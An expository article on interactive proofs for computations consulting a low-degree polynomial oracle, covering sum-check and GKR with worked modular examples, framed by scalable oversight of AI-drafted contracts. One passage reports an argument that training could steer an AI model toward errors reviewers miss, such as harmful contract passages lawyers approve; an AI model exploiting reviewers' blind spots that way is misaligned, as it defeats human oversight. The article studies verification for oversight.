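# Checking computations that consult a low-degree polynomial oracle

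## What does it mean to check a computation that consults an oracle?

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a more powerful prover, which it has no reason to trust, to decide whether to believe the prover's claim. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s. Unlike the reader of a written proof, the verifier asks questions, and there is a tiny chance that it accepts an invalid proof, as Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. In return, the verifier can check computations that it lacks the resources to repeat.

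The classical protocols work only when someone can write down the whole computation mathematically. Many practical computations stop along the way to look up a record, run a web search or ask a person for an opinion. Theorists model such a source as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but whose inner workings they cannot see. For an arbitrary oracle, no protocol with a single prover lets the verifier check every such computation with few queries. But when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial (a formula of additions and multiplications in which the variables appear only to small powers), *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a protocol in which the verifier makes one query.

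### From a contract to a formula

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the standard example, which is training a language model to draft laws or legal contracts. Small errors in such texts matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. To train the model, its developers need to know whether a given draft is right, meaning that competent people would judge it to be right. Suppose a contract has 4,000 passages and a lawyer needs six minutes to check each one. Judging one draft then takes 400 hours, and training requires a great many judgments.

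The model could output an unsupported claim that lawyers would approve every passage. The developers want to test that claim while having a lawyer review only a few passages.

Stating the problem exactly takes an input x, a procedure C and an oracle O. The input is the contract together with the client's instructions. The procedure fixes which questions go to the lawyers and how their answers combine into a verdict. The oracle is the function that takes a question to the lawyers' answer. The prover's claim is then

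C^O(x) = 1,

which reads "the procedure C, run on x with access to O, outputs 1", where 1 stands for yes.

Chen and colleagues take C to be an oracle circuit. An ordinary Boolean circuit is a network without loops in which AND, OR and NOT gates turn a string of input bits into a single output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. An oracle circuit also has oracle gates, whose input bits encode a question and whose output is O's answer. The simplest circuit for the contract has 4,000 oracle gates, one per passage. The question at each gate is whether its passage does what the client asked for, and a tree of AND gates combines the answers.

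A circuit with a single output bit can still be used to check claims about longer outputs. If the prover claims that a computation yields 731, the circuit can run the computation, compare the result with 731 and output 1 if they match. To claim that the answer is no, the prover adds a NOT gate at the end.

The verifier needs C, but the full list of C's gates may be too long to read in the time it has. The protocols therefore require C to have a short description from which a simple program can generate the full circuit. The contract procedure meets this condition because it can be described in one line as "ask the same question about every passage and require a yes each time."

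Running C on x produces a list of questions and answers (q₁, y₁), (q₂, y₂) and so on, one pair for each oracle gate. To support a false claim, a prover must give an answer yᵢ that differs from O(qᵢ), include a question qᵢ that C would not have sent at that point, or falsify the logic that leads from the answers to the output. The verifier can expose a false answer with one oracle query if it checks the right pair. A false question can be harder to expose, because the verifier must work out what the question should have been.

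### Questions that depend on earlier answers

How hard that is depends on whether the answer to one question affects what is asked next. Suppose clause 9 of the contract allows ten days for "delivery", and clause 2, which defines the word, is not quite clear. The procedure first asks whether delivery means arrival at the buyer's warehouse. If so, it then asks whether ten days is enough for the goods to get there. If not, it asks whether ten days is enough to hand them to a carrier. These queries are *adaptive*, because nobody can write down the second question from the contract alone. The queries in the passage-by-passage procedure are *nonadaptive*, because x determines all 4,000 questions before any answer comes in.

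One can always remove adaptivity by asking every question that might arise. Here that means asking three questions instead of two. For a chain of 20 yes-or-no questions, each depending on all the answers before it, this can take 2²⁰ − 1 questions, more than a million.

Adaptivity allows true answers to mislead the verifier. Suppose the lawyers would read "delivery" as arrival at the warehouse, but the prover reports the opposite. The prover then turns to the question about the carrier and accurately reports that the lawyers think ten days is plenty. A verifier that checks only this second answer will find no error, because the false answer came one step earlier. In a longer chain, it could have come many steps earlier.

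Chen and colleagues track this by sorting the oracle gates into levels, so that a question may depend only on answers from lower levels. They write d for the number of levels, so d = 1 for the passage-by-passage procedure and d = 2 for the question about delivery. Realistic procedures usually seem to have more than one level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. They count both search results and human judgments as oracle answers, so the question of whether a particular study is flawed depends on an earlier query that found the study.

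### When the verifier should accept

In each round of a protocol, the verifier sends a message and the prover replies. The verifier may use randomness to choose its messages, and at the end it accepts or rejects.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. In Chen and colleagues' definition for interactive proofs, the verifier accepts with certainty.

*Soundness* concerns false claims. The soundness error is the largest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover adopts.

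Soundness is the hard part. In the obvious protocol for the contract, the verifier picks 40 of the 4,000 passages at random and asks a lawyer about each. If exactly one passage is bad, the claim C^O(x) = 1 is false, but the verifier misses the bad passage with probability 99%, which is the soundness error. To reduce this error to one half by sampling alone, the verifier would have to ask about 2,000 passages.

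Soundness error bounds the probability, over the verifier's coin tosses, that the verifier accepts a fixed false claim. An error of 1% does not mean that 1% of accepted claims are false, because that share also depends on how often the prover submits false ones. The verifier can reduce the error by repeating the protocol. If the soundness error is one half, and the verifier runs the protocol 20 times in succession with fresh coins and accepts only if every run succeeds, it accepts a false claim with probability below one in a million, but makes 20 times as many queries.

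Theorists distinguish two strengths of soundness. A *proof* is sound against any cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against provers with limited computing power, formally those that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). As Thaler puts it, an argument allows convincing "proofs" of false statements to exist, so long as finding one would take exorbitant computing power. Each argument relies on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard, for instance that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same cryptographic fingerprint. When the prover is an AI model running on actual hardware, limited computing power seems a mild assumption, so soundness depends mainly on whether the problem is as hard as assumed. Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree oracles is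 an argument.

The original definition of an interactive proof allowed the prover unlimited computing power and required only that the verifier run in polynomial time. This is little use for delegating a polynomial-time computation, since the verifier could do the job alone. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) sets a stricter standard, meant for a client who hands work to a server. The honest prover should run in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, which is little more than it takes to read the input. Protocols that meet this standard are called *doubly efficient*.

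The limit on the prover applies only to the honest strategy. The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* stresses that a doubly efficient proof must still withstand every cheating strategy, feasible or not. Chen and colleagues also use the term for arguments, which need only withstand feasible cheating strategies. Because their computations consult an oracle, they require the verifier to make far fewer queries than there are oracle gates in C.

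### Counting the costs

Five quantities describe the resources a protocol uses. Verifier time and prover time are the numbers of computing steps each party takes. Communication is the number of bits they exchange, and the number of rounds is how many times they go back and forth. The fifth quantity is the number of oracle queries the verifier makes.

The formal model counts queries as part of verifier time, and once the machine has written out a question, it receives the answer in one step. For the contract, this hides how long an answer takes. If a question takes an hour of a lawyer's attention, a computer that performs a billion steps a second gets through 3.6 trillion steps while it waits. A protocol that saves one question by adding a trillion steps would therefore finish sooner, even though a single count of steps would make it look far slower. A database lookup may take only milliseconds,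 so a verifier could sensibly prefer more lookups to a more elaborate protocol.

The length of the oracle queries matters as well as their number. A protocol that makes only one query saves no reading if that query contains everything to be checked. The theorems therefore include the maximum query length as a separate parameter, which affects both the communication and the verifier's running time.

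An honest prover also needs answers to all 4,000 questions, because it has to evaluate C. If lawyers had to answer them, the scheme would save nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore interpret oracle access differently for the two sides. When the prover queries O, the AI model predicts what a person would say, based on its training, but when the verifier queries O, a person answers. Human effort then depends only on the verifier's queries, however long the computation is.

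This reading assumes that the model predicts human judgment very accurately on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems. Mistaken predictions threaten completeness, because if an honest prover predicts a lawyer's answer wrongly, the verifier may reject a true claim. They don't affect the bound on accepting false claims, which holds for any prover.

### What the verifier takes for granted

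Checking the computation does not establish that C is a good procedure or that O gives good answers. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates two assumptions: that the full procedure, carried out with all its human judgments, would give a safe answer, and that carrying it out in full would take too much work. An interactive protocol addresses the amount of work. It shows, up to the soundness error, that following the procedure would have produced the claimed result, but the safety of that result must be established separately.

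Requiring the verifier to know C is somewhat less demanding than it sounds, because C only has to evaluate a contract. The model may draft the contract by any method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further in a second version of the caffeine example, where the researcher supplies no plan. The model proposes a plan and justifies each step, and the procedure is then to check that every step is clearly correct and carry out the plan. The verifier still needs a procedure for recognising a good result. Where people have no such procedure, the claim C^O(x) = 1 cannot be written down, and Chen and colleagues list that case among their open problems.

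The demand on the oracle is harder to meet when the oracle is a group of people. Unlike a function, lawyers do not always give the same answer to the same question. Random disagreement is the easier problem, because a procedure can ask several people and take the majority answer. Asking more people does not help if they are wrong in a consistent direction. Irving therefore wants the procedure to reach its verdict through other questions, avoiding the ones people get wrong, though he acknowledges that this is a difficult requirement.

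There is also reason to think that training would steer an AI model's output toward such weak spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same could happen with contracts. If training has taught the model to write harmful passages that lawyers approve, then the claim C^O(x) = 1 is true of the contract, and the verifier in a complete protocol will accept that claim.

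## Why does a low-degree polynomial expose an error at a random point?

A verifier that spot-checks a list of 4,000 answers will probably miss a single false one. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by encoding the list as a low-degree polynomial. Two lists that differ in a single entry give polynomials that differ at almost every point, so comparing the polynomials at one random point will almost certainly reveal the difference.

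### Arithmetic in a finite field

These polynomials use a finite number system consisting of the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a chosen prime. After every addition or multiplication, we replace the result with its remainder on division by p. For example, when p = 11, 7 + 8 = 4 because 15 leaves remainder 4, and 7 × 8 = 1 because 56 leaves remainder 1.

A *field* is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero, and the usual rules of algebra hold. Modulo 11, dividing by 7 means multiplying by its inverse, 8, since 7 × 8 = 1. When the modulus is prime, every nonzero number has an inverse. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives the integers modulo 6 as an example of a system that is not a field, because 2, 3 and 4 have no inverses.

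A root of a polynomial is a point where it equals zero. Modulo 6, 3x has roots at x = 0, 2 and 4, although a straight line should have only one. This cannot happen in a field, because there a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Below, F is a finite field and |F| is the number of its elements.

### How often two polynomials can agree

The degree of a polynomial in one variable is its highest power, so 4x³ + 2x + 1 has degree 3. Let P and Q be two different polynomials of degree at most d. They agree exactly where their difference h = P − Q is zero.

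Suppose r₁ is a root of h = P − Q. Long division gives h(x) = (x − r₁)h₁(x), where h₁ has degree one lower. At a second root r₂, the product (r₂ − r₁)h₁(r₂) is zero but r₂ − r₁ is not, so r₂ must be a root of h₁, and we can divide out x − r₂ in the same way. Each division lowers the degree by one, so h has at most d roots. P and Q therefore agree on at most d points, and a random point from F exposes the difference with probability at least 1 − d/|F|.

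"Low degree" therefore means low compared with the size of the field. Modulo 5, the polynomial x⁵ − x has degree 5 and is zero at all five points, so sampling cannot distinguish it from the zero polynomial. Over a field with about a million elements, a nonzero polynomial of degree 5 is zero at at most five of them.

Wang gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether the strings are equal. Alice uses her bits as coefficients to form a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ. She picks a random r from a field with at least n² elements and sends Bob r and her polynomial's value at r. Bob evaluates his own polynomial at r and compares the two values. If the strings differ, he wrongly concludes that they are equal with probability at most 1/n. For n = 4,000, Alice's message takes 48 bits instead of 4,000, and the probability of error is at most 1 in 4,000.

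Bob can do this because he has a complete string to compare with Alice's, but the verifier of a contract has no list of correct answers.

### Several variables

Polynomials in several variables have two kinds of degree. The *total degree* is the largest sum of exponents in any one term, while the *degree in a variable* is that variable's highest exponent. In x²y + xy³, the total degree is 4, the degree in x is 2 and the degree in y is 3. A polynomial is *multilinear* if its degree in every variable is at most 1, as in 2xyz + x. A multilinear polynomial in m variables has total degree at most m.

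A polynomial in several variables can have far more roots than its degree. The product xy has total degree 2 but is zero whenever x or y is, which happens at 2|F| − 1 points. What stays small is the fraction of points that are roots. The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* makes this exact. If h is a nonzero polynomial of total degree d in m variables, and one draws r₁, …, r_m independently and uniformly from F, then

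Pr[h(r₁, …, r_m) = 0] ≤ d/|F|.

The number of variables does not appear in the bound. The proof goes by induction on m, and the one-variable case is the root count above. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, sorts the terms of h by powers of the last variable:

h = h₀ + h₁x_m + h₂x_m² + …,

where each hᵢ involves only the first m − 1 variables. Let k be the largest index for which hₖ is not the zero polynomial. Since hₖ has total degree at most d − k, the induction hypothesis says that the first m − 1 random coordinates make it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If they do not, what remains is a one-variable polynomial of degree k in x_m, and the last coordinate hits one of its roots with probability at most k/|F|. The two probabilities add up to d/|F|.

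Øystein Ore proved the finite-field case in 1922, and computer scientists arrived at versions of it between 1978 and 1980. Bishnoi, Clark and colleagues (2015) point out in *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* that some of these versions count degree differently. If a nonzero h has degree at most k in each variable, with k below |F|, then it is nonzero on at least (|F| − k)^m points. For xy, this gives the exact number of roots, 2|F| − 1, while the bound by total degree gives 2|F|. For x + y, the bound by total degree is exact, at |F| roots, and the per-variable bound is nearly twice as large. Neither result implies the other, but both are far more than good enough in a large field.

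### From logic to arithmetic

To use any of this on a computation, one has to express logic as algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, three rules suffice:

- x AND y becomes xy
- NOT x becomes 1 − x
- x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

This translation is called *arithmetization*. Take the clause about delivery within ten days. Let a = 1 if "delivery" means arrival at the warehouse, b = 1 if ten days is enough to get the goods there, and c = 1 if ten days is enough to hand them to a carrier. The clause passes if (a AND b) OR ((NOT a) AND c), which becomes

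1 − (1 − ab)(1 − (1 − a)c) = ab + (1 − a)c − a(1 − a)bc.

When a is 0 or 1, the last term vanishes, so the shorter polynomial ab + (1 − a)c has the same value in every real case. But the two polynomials differ elsewhere. At a = 2, b = 1, c = 1, the longer one equals 3 and the shorter one equals 1. The contract doesn't determine which is right, because no clause can have a = 2.

The longer polynomial has total degree 4 and the shorter one has total degree 2. This gap can grow quickly because each AND or OR gate can produce a polynomial whose degree is the sum of its inputs' degrees, so the degree may double with every layer. After forty layers it could exceed a trillion, which is one reason the GKR protocol verifies a circuit layer by layer.

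The three rules don't work on an oracle gate, because they translate a formula and the parties have no formula for O. They have only the answers it returns.

### Extending a table of values

One can still build a polynomial from the answers alone. Let f be any function that assigns a field element to each string of m bits, so that its table has 2^m entries. An *extension* of f is a polynomial over F that agrees with f on all those strings. Thaler gives the formula for the multilinear one:

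f̃(x₁, …, x_m) = Σ_w f(w) · χ_w(x₁, …, x_m),

where w runs over all strings of m bits and

χ_w(x₁, …, x_m) = Π_i (x_i w_i + (1 − x_i)(1 − w_i)).

Each factor of χ_w is the arithmetized statement "x_i equals w_i". At a Boolean point (one with all coordinates 0 or 1), χ_w is 1 if the point is w and 0 otherwise, so the sum at w equals the entry f(w). At any other point, the formula gives a weighted sum of the entries.

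Thaler's example is a table with four entries, modulo 5: f(0,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 2, f(1,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 4. Its multilinear extension is

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 2(1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂) + 4x₁x₂,

which simplifies to 1 + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. At the non-Boolean point (3, 4) the weights on the four entries, in the order just given, are 1, 2, 1 and 2 modulo 5. The value is 1·1 + 2·2 + 1·1 + 2·4 = 14, which is 4 modulo 5.

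A function has many extensions, but only one is multilinear. Suppose there were two different multilinear extensions, and let h be their difference. Then h is multilinear, has at least one term, and is zero at every Boolean point. If we take a term of h with the fewest variables, set those variables to 1 and set all the others to 0, every other term vanishes because it contains a variable set to 0. So h is nonzero at a Boolean point, which is a contradiction.

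The general name is *low-degree extension*, because the polynomial can use fewer variables if its degree is allowed to rise. For a table of 4,096 entries, it can use 12 variables with degree 1 in each, since 2¹² = 4,096. If the table is arranged as a 16 × 16 × 16 grid, it can use three variables with degree at most 15 in each. With a single variable, the degree may reach 4,095, and for yes-or-no answers it can't be much lower. A non-constant polynomial of degree d in one variable takes each of the values 0 and 1 at most d times, so it can match at most 2d yes-or-no answers.

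Chen and colleagues' formal definition of a low-degree oracle encodes each question as a single field element, so the polynomial has only one variable. Read literally, with single-bit answers, the definition would allow few oracles other than those that always give the same answer. Their database example avoids this problem by giving each bit of the question its own variable.

### What one changed entry does

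Suppose someone changes f(1,1) in Thaler's table from 4 to 3. The table below gives the extension at all 25 points modulo 5, with the new value after an arrow wherever it differs.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 3 → 4 |
| x₁ = 2 | 1 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 3 |
| x₁ = 3 | 1 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
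| x₁ = 4 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 |

Changing one of the four entries changed 16 of the 25 values. In general, changing f(w) by c changes the extension by c·χ_w. Each of the m factors in χ_w is zero for one value of its variable, so the extension changes at (|F| − 1)^m of the |F|^m points, which is nearly all of them when the field is large.

In the contract example, each passage has a 12-bit label, and the 96 spare labels have the value 1. Over a field of about a million elements, changing one answer leaves the extension unchanged at only about 12 points in a million. Changing many answers does not help a cheating prover, because the difference between the two extensions still has total degree at most 12. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, they therefore agree at no more than about 12 points in a million.

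Error-correcting codes work on this principle. A code replaces each message with a longer string, chosen so that the strings for any two messages differ in many positions, so a receiver can detect or repair damage. Evaluating a polynomial at every point gives one such string, and the strings from all polynomials up to a given total degree form a *Reed–Muller code*, named after Reed and Muller, who studied the binary case in 1954. Bishnoi and colleagues observe that the smallest number of positions in which two different strings of the code differ equals the smallest number of points where a nonzero polynomial up to that degree is nonzero. For total degree d below |F|, this is a fraction 1 − d/|F| of all positions.

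Other codes also spread out differences, and Thaler notes that many of these proof systems could in principle use them. But polynomials have extra structure that lets the prover and verifier work efficiently, for instance in the sum-check protocol.

The encoded string for the contract would have about 10⁷² positions, so nobody writes it down. The verifier needs only the correct value at one random position.

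### Having an extension and having access to it

Every function on m bits has a multilinear extension of total degree at most m, even a function whose values were chosen by coin flips. We therefore learn nothing about an oracle from the fact that it has a low-degree extension.

If no coordinate of a point is 0 or 1, the extension's value there depends on every entry of the table, because every factor in every χ_w is nonzero and so every entry has a nonzero weight in the sum. Changing a single entry changes the value, so someone who knows all the entries but one still cannot determine it. A random point over a large field almost always has no coordinate equal to 0 or 1.

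Thaler describes two ways to compute the value from the table. The first reads the entries in a single pass, stores only about m field elements, and takes time proportional to m·2^m. The second takes time proportional to 2^m but also needs memory proportional to 2^m. Both read the whole table. For the contract, the verifier would have to collect all 4,000 answers to compute a single value that was meant to make collecting them unnecessary. If the oracle accepts any question up to 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of plain text, the table has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to read.

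Some functions have multilinear extensions that are quick to evaluate. For example, if f is the AND of all m bits, its multilinear extension is the product x₁x₂…x_m, which takes m − 1 multiplications to evaluate. But this requires knowing the formula for f, which the parties don't have when f is an oracle.

The prover could supply the value, but the verifier has no reason to believe it, so results about low-degree oracles assume a trusted source. Chen and colleagues state the convention that parties with access to a low-degree oracle may query its polynomial at any field point, including points that encode no actual question. A lawyer can say whether passage 17 does what the client asked for, but no passage corresponds to a label with a 3 and a 4 among its coordinates. The convention assumes that a single query there still returns the correct value.

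## How do sum-check and GKR verify a computation without an oracle?

When a computation consults no oracle, the verifier has a formula for every step, so it can often compute a polynomial's value at a non-Boolean point on its own. *Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the sum-check protocol, which uses one such value to check a sum with exponentially many terms. The later GKR protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, runs sum-check once for each layer of a circuit.

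### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in v variables over a finite field F, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover claims that the values of g at all 2^v Boolean points add up to C:

Σ g(b₁, b₂, …, b_v) = C, where each bᵢ is 0 or 1.

With 40 variables, this sum has more than a trillion terms. The protocol gets rid of one variable per round.

1. In round 1, the prover sends a polynomial t₁(X) in one variable. It claims that t₁ equals s₁(X) = Σ g(X, b₂, …, b_v), where the sum runs over b₂, …, b_v. The verifier checks that t₁ has degree at most d and that t₁(0) + t₁(1) = C. It then sends the prover a random field element r₁, called a challenge.
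2. In round i, the prover sends tᵢ(X) and claims that it equals sᵢ(X) = Σ g(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, X, bᵢ₊₁, …, b_v). The verifier checks the degree, checks that tᵢ(0) + tᵢ(1) = tᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁), and sends a random rᵢ.
3. After round v, no variables are left to sum over. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, r_v) and accepts if it equals t_v(r_v).

The first check works because s₁(X) keeps the first variable as X and sums over the rest, so s₁(0) + s₁(1) is the whole sum. Setting X to r₁ leaves a sum with half as many terms, and the prover must defend a claim about that sum in the next round.

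For a polynomial in v = 40 variables, with degree at most 2 in each, the prover sends three coefficients per round, or 120 field elements in all. The honest prover still does work proportional to 2^v.

### A run modulo 97

Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 1, with arithmetic modulo 97. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the total is 9. An honest prover claims 9 and sends

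s₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 2.

The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 2 + 7 = 9 and sends the challenge 10. Since s₁(10) = 52, the prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52. It sends

s₂(Y) = g(10, Y) = 10Y + 21.

The verifier checks that 21 + 31 = 52 and sends the challenge 20. The prover's polynomial gives s₂(20) = 221, which is 27 modulo 97. The verifier computes g(10, 20) = 200 + 20 + 1 = 221 from the formula, also gets 27 modulo 97, and accepts.

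Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. It can't send the true line, 5X + 2, because 2 + 7 is not 10, so it sends a different one, say 6X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 8. This passes the first check. But at the challenge 10 the false line equals 62 and the true one equals 52, so the prover now has to defend the false claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 62. It sends 20Y + 21, which passes because 21 + 41 = 62. At the challenge 20 this line equals 421, which is 33 modulo 97, but g(10, 20) is 27, so the verifier rejects.

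The prover would have escaped detection if the first challenge had been 0, because the lines 6X + 2 and 5X + 2 agree at X = 0. Its next claim would then have been true, and it could have answered honestly from then on. By choosing a different false line, the prover can move the crossing point, but it can't add a second one. With the best strategy, it escapes in round 1 with probability 1/97 and, if that fails, in round 2 with probability 1/97. It therefore escapes on 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs of challenges, or about 2.05%.

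The prover must commit to each polynomial before it sees the challenge. If it had known that the first challenge would be 10, it could have sent 56X + 74. This line's values at 0 and 1 are 74 and 33, which add up to 10 modulo 97, and its value at 10 is the correct 52.

The degree check is just as necessary. Without it, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 96 that equals 5X + 2 everywhere except at X = 0, where it equals 3. That polynomial passes the first check, since 3 + 7 = 10, and agrees with the true line at 96 of the 97 possible challenges.

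### Why the soundness error is at most vd/|F|

Suppose the claimed total C is false. The true polynomial s₁ satisfies s₁(0) + s₁(1) ≠ C, so the prover must send some t₁ ≠ s₁ to pass the first check. Unless t₁ and s₁ agree at r₁, the value t₁(r₁) is then a false claim about the remaining sum, and the same reasoning applies in round 2. If the polynomials never agree at a challenge, then t_v(r_v) differs from s_v(r_v), which equals g(r₁, …, r_v), and the final check fails.

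To be accepted, the prover therefore needs at least one round in which tᵢ ≠ sᵢ but tᵢ(rᵢ) = sᵢ(rᵢ). Both polynomials have degree at most d, so they agree on at most d points, and a random challenge hits one of them with probability at most d/|F|. Adding this up over v rounds gives

soundness error ≤ vd/|F|.

In the example, v = 2 and d = 1, so the bound is 2/97, or about 2.06%, barely above the best cheating strategy's success probability. Practical fields are much larger. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. In that field, summing a polynomial in 40 variables, with degree at most 2 in each, has a soundness error below 1 in 10¹⁶.

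The verifier evaluates g only once, in the final step, at a random point that is almost certainly not Boolean. In the example, it checked a claim about g at four Boolean points without computing g at any of them. Before the final step, the verifier needs only the bound d on the degrees, and it picks its challenges at random, independently of g. The protocol would work equally well for a polynomial that encodes an oracle's answers, if the verifier had some way to get the polynomial's value at the final random point.

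### How Shamir reached IP = PSPACE

Sum-check can verify a count of the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. The rules for AND, OR and NOT turn a formula in n variables into a polynomial. At a Boolean point, the polynomial is 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 if it does not, so its sum over all Boolean points is the number of satisfying assignments. The field must have a prime number of elements greater than 2ⁿ so that the total cannot wrap around. The clause about delivery has three variables, and four of its eight assignments satisfy it. Nobody knows an efficient way to count the satisfying assignments of a formula with 100 variables, but the verifier can check a claimed count in 100 rounds because it can evaluate the polynomial at the final point gate by gate.

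This includes the claim that the count is zero. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula can be true, but nobody knows of a comparably short written proof for every formula that can't be. Lund and colleagues used their technique to prove that every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy, which includes both kinds of claim and many others, has an interactive proof.

In December 1989, Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, because a program with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange of messages and calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier. PSPACE is therefore equal to IP, the class of problems that have such proofs.

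Shamir worked with statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …, the formula φ is true". Any problem in PSPACE reduces to deciding whether a statement of this form holds. He turned the statement into arithmetic by replacing "there is" with a sum over the values 0 and 1, and "for every" with a product over them. The statement is true exactly when the resulting number is nonzero, and the prover supplies a prime modulo which it stays nonzero. At each "for every", the verifier checks the product t(0) · t(1) instead of the sum t(0) + t(1) used in sum-check.

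The multiplications make the degree grow, as they do with AND and OR gates. Each "for every" can double the degree in the variables introduced before it, so the prover would soon have to send polynomials with too many coefficients to write down. The field would also have to be far larger than the degree for the bound d/|F| to be small.

Shamir avoided this by rewriting the statement. SLMath's *Worksheet A.3* (2021), which works through his proof, calls a formula *simple* if at most one "for every" comes between a variable's introduction and any of its uses. Copying variables can make any formula simple. Just after a "for every", one introduces a copy of the old variable, requires the two to be equal, and uses the copy from then on. Each variable then passes through at most one product, so its degree doubles at most once.

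This proof puts no limit on the honest prover's work. *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017) explains why that matters even for easy problems. A computation that takes T steps and s bits of memory becomes a statement with about s · log T variables, and the prover's running time is exponential in that number. For a program that takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and 20 bits of memory, the statement has 400 variables, ignoring constants, so the prover would need 2⁴⁰⁰ steps.

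### The layer equation of GKR

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum avoided this overhead by applying sum-check to the circuit itself. They start from an *arithmetic circuit*, whose gates add or multiply two field elements. The rules for AND, OR and NOT convert a Boolean circuit into an arithmetic one. The circuit must also be *layered*, so that each gate in layer i takes its inputs from layer i + 1. Layer 0 holds the output and layer D holds the input x, where D is the circuit's depth.

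Let Wᵢ be the function that takes the binary label of a gate in layer i to the value of that gate, and let W̃ᵢ be its multilinear extension. Two more functions describe the wiring. The function addᵢ(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a in layer i adds the values of gates b and c in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The function multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Call their multilinear extensions Aᵢ and Mᵢ. In the simplified form that Thaler uses, the layer equation is

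W̃ᵢ(z) = Σ [ Aᵢ(z, b, c) · (W̃ᵢ₊₁(b) + W̃ᵢ₊₁(c)) + Mᵢ(z, b, c) · W̃ᵢ₊₁(b) · W̃ᵢ₊₁(c) ],

where b and c run over all labels in layer i + 1.

If z is the label of a gate, the wiring functions are zero for every pair (b, c) except the gate's two inputs. The sum then reduces to the total or product of those inputs' values, which is the gate's value. So the two sides agree at all Boolean points. Both are multilinear in z, and a function on those points has only one multilinear extension, so they agree everywhere.

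The right-hand side is a sum over Boolean points of a polynomial with degree at most 2 in each variable, so sum-check can be applied to it. Writing the equation requires a formula for each kind of gate, but there is no such formula for an oracle gate.

### Going down one layer

For example, a small circuit has inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4, and its arithmetic is again modulo 97. In layer 1, gate 0 multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15, and gate 1 adds 2 and 4 to get 6. The output gate multiplies 15 by 6 to get 90.

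The output gate is the only gate in its layer, so it needs no label. Its wiring polynomial is M₀(b, c) = (1 − b)c, which is 1 when b = 0 and c = 1 and is 0 at the other Boolean points. The extension of layer 1 is W̃₁(b) = 15 − 9b. The claim that the output is 90 becomes

90 = Σ (1 − b) · c · (15 − 9b) · (15 − 9c), where b and c are each 0 or 1.

The prover and verifier run sum-check on this claim. The prover sends 54X² + 50X + 90, whose values at 0 and 1 are 90 and 0. The verifier sends the challenge 3, where the polynomial equals 47. The prover then sends 75Y² + 69Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 47. The verifier sends a second challenge, 5, where this polynomial equals 86.

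For the final check, the verifier needs M₀(3, 5) · W̃₁(3) · W̃₁(5). It knows the wiring, so it can compute M₀(3, 5) = −10, or 87. It can't compute W̃₁(3) and W̃₁(5) without evaluating the gates in layer 1, so it asks the prover, who replies with 85 and 67. The product 87 · 85 · 67 is indeed 86 modulo 97.

The verifier has turned one claim about layer 0 into two claims about layer 1. If it checked both separately, it would have four claims about layer 2 and more than a trillion after forty layers. So it merges the two claims into one. It draws the line ℓ(t) = 3 + 2t, which equals 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1, and the prover sends a polynomial q(t) that should equal W̃₁(ℓ(t)). Here q(t) = 85 + 79t. The verifier checks that q(0) = 85 and q(1) = 67, picks a random t, say 4, and computes q(4) = 13. Since ℓ(4) = 11, the only claim left is W̃₁(11) = 13.

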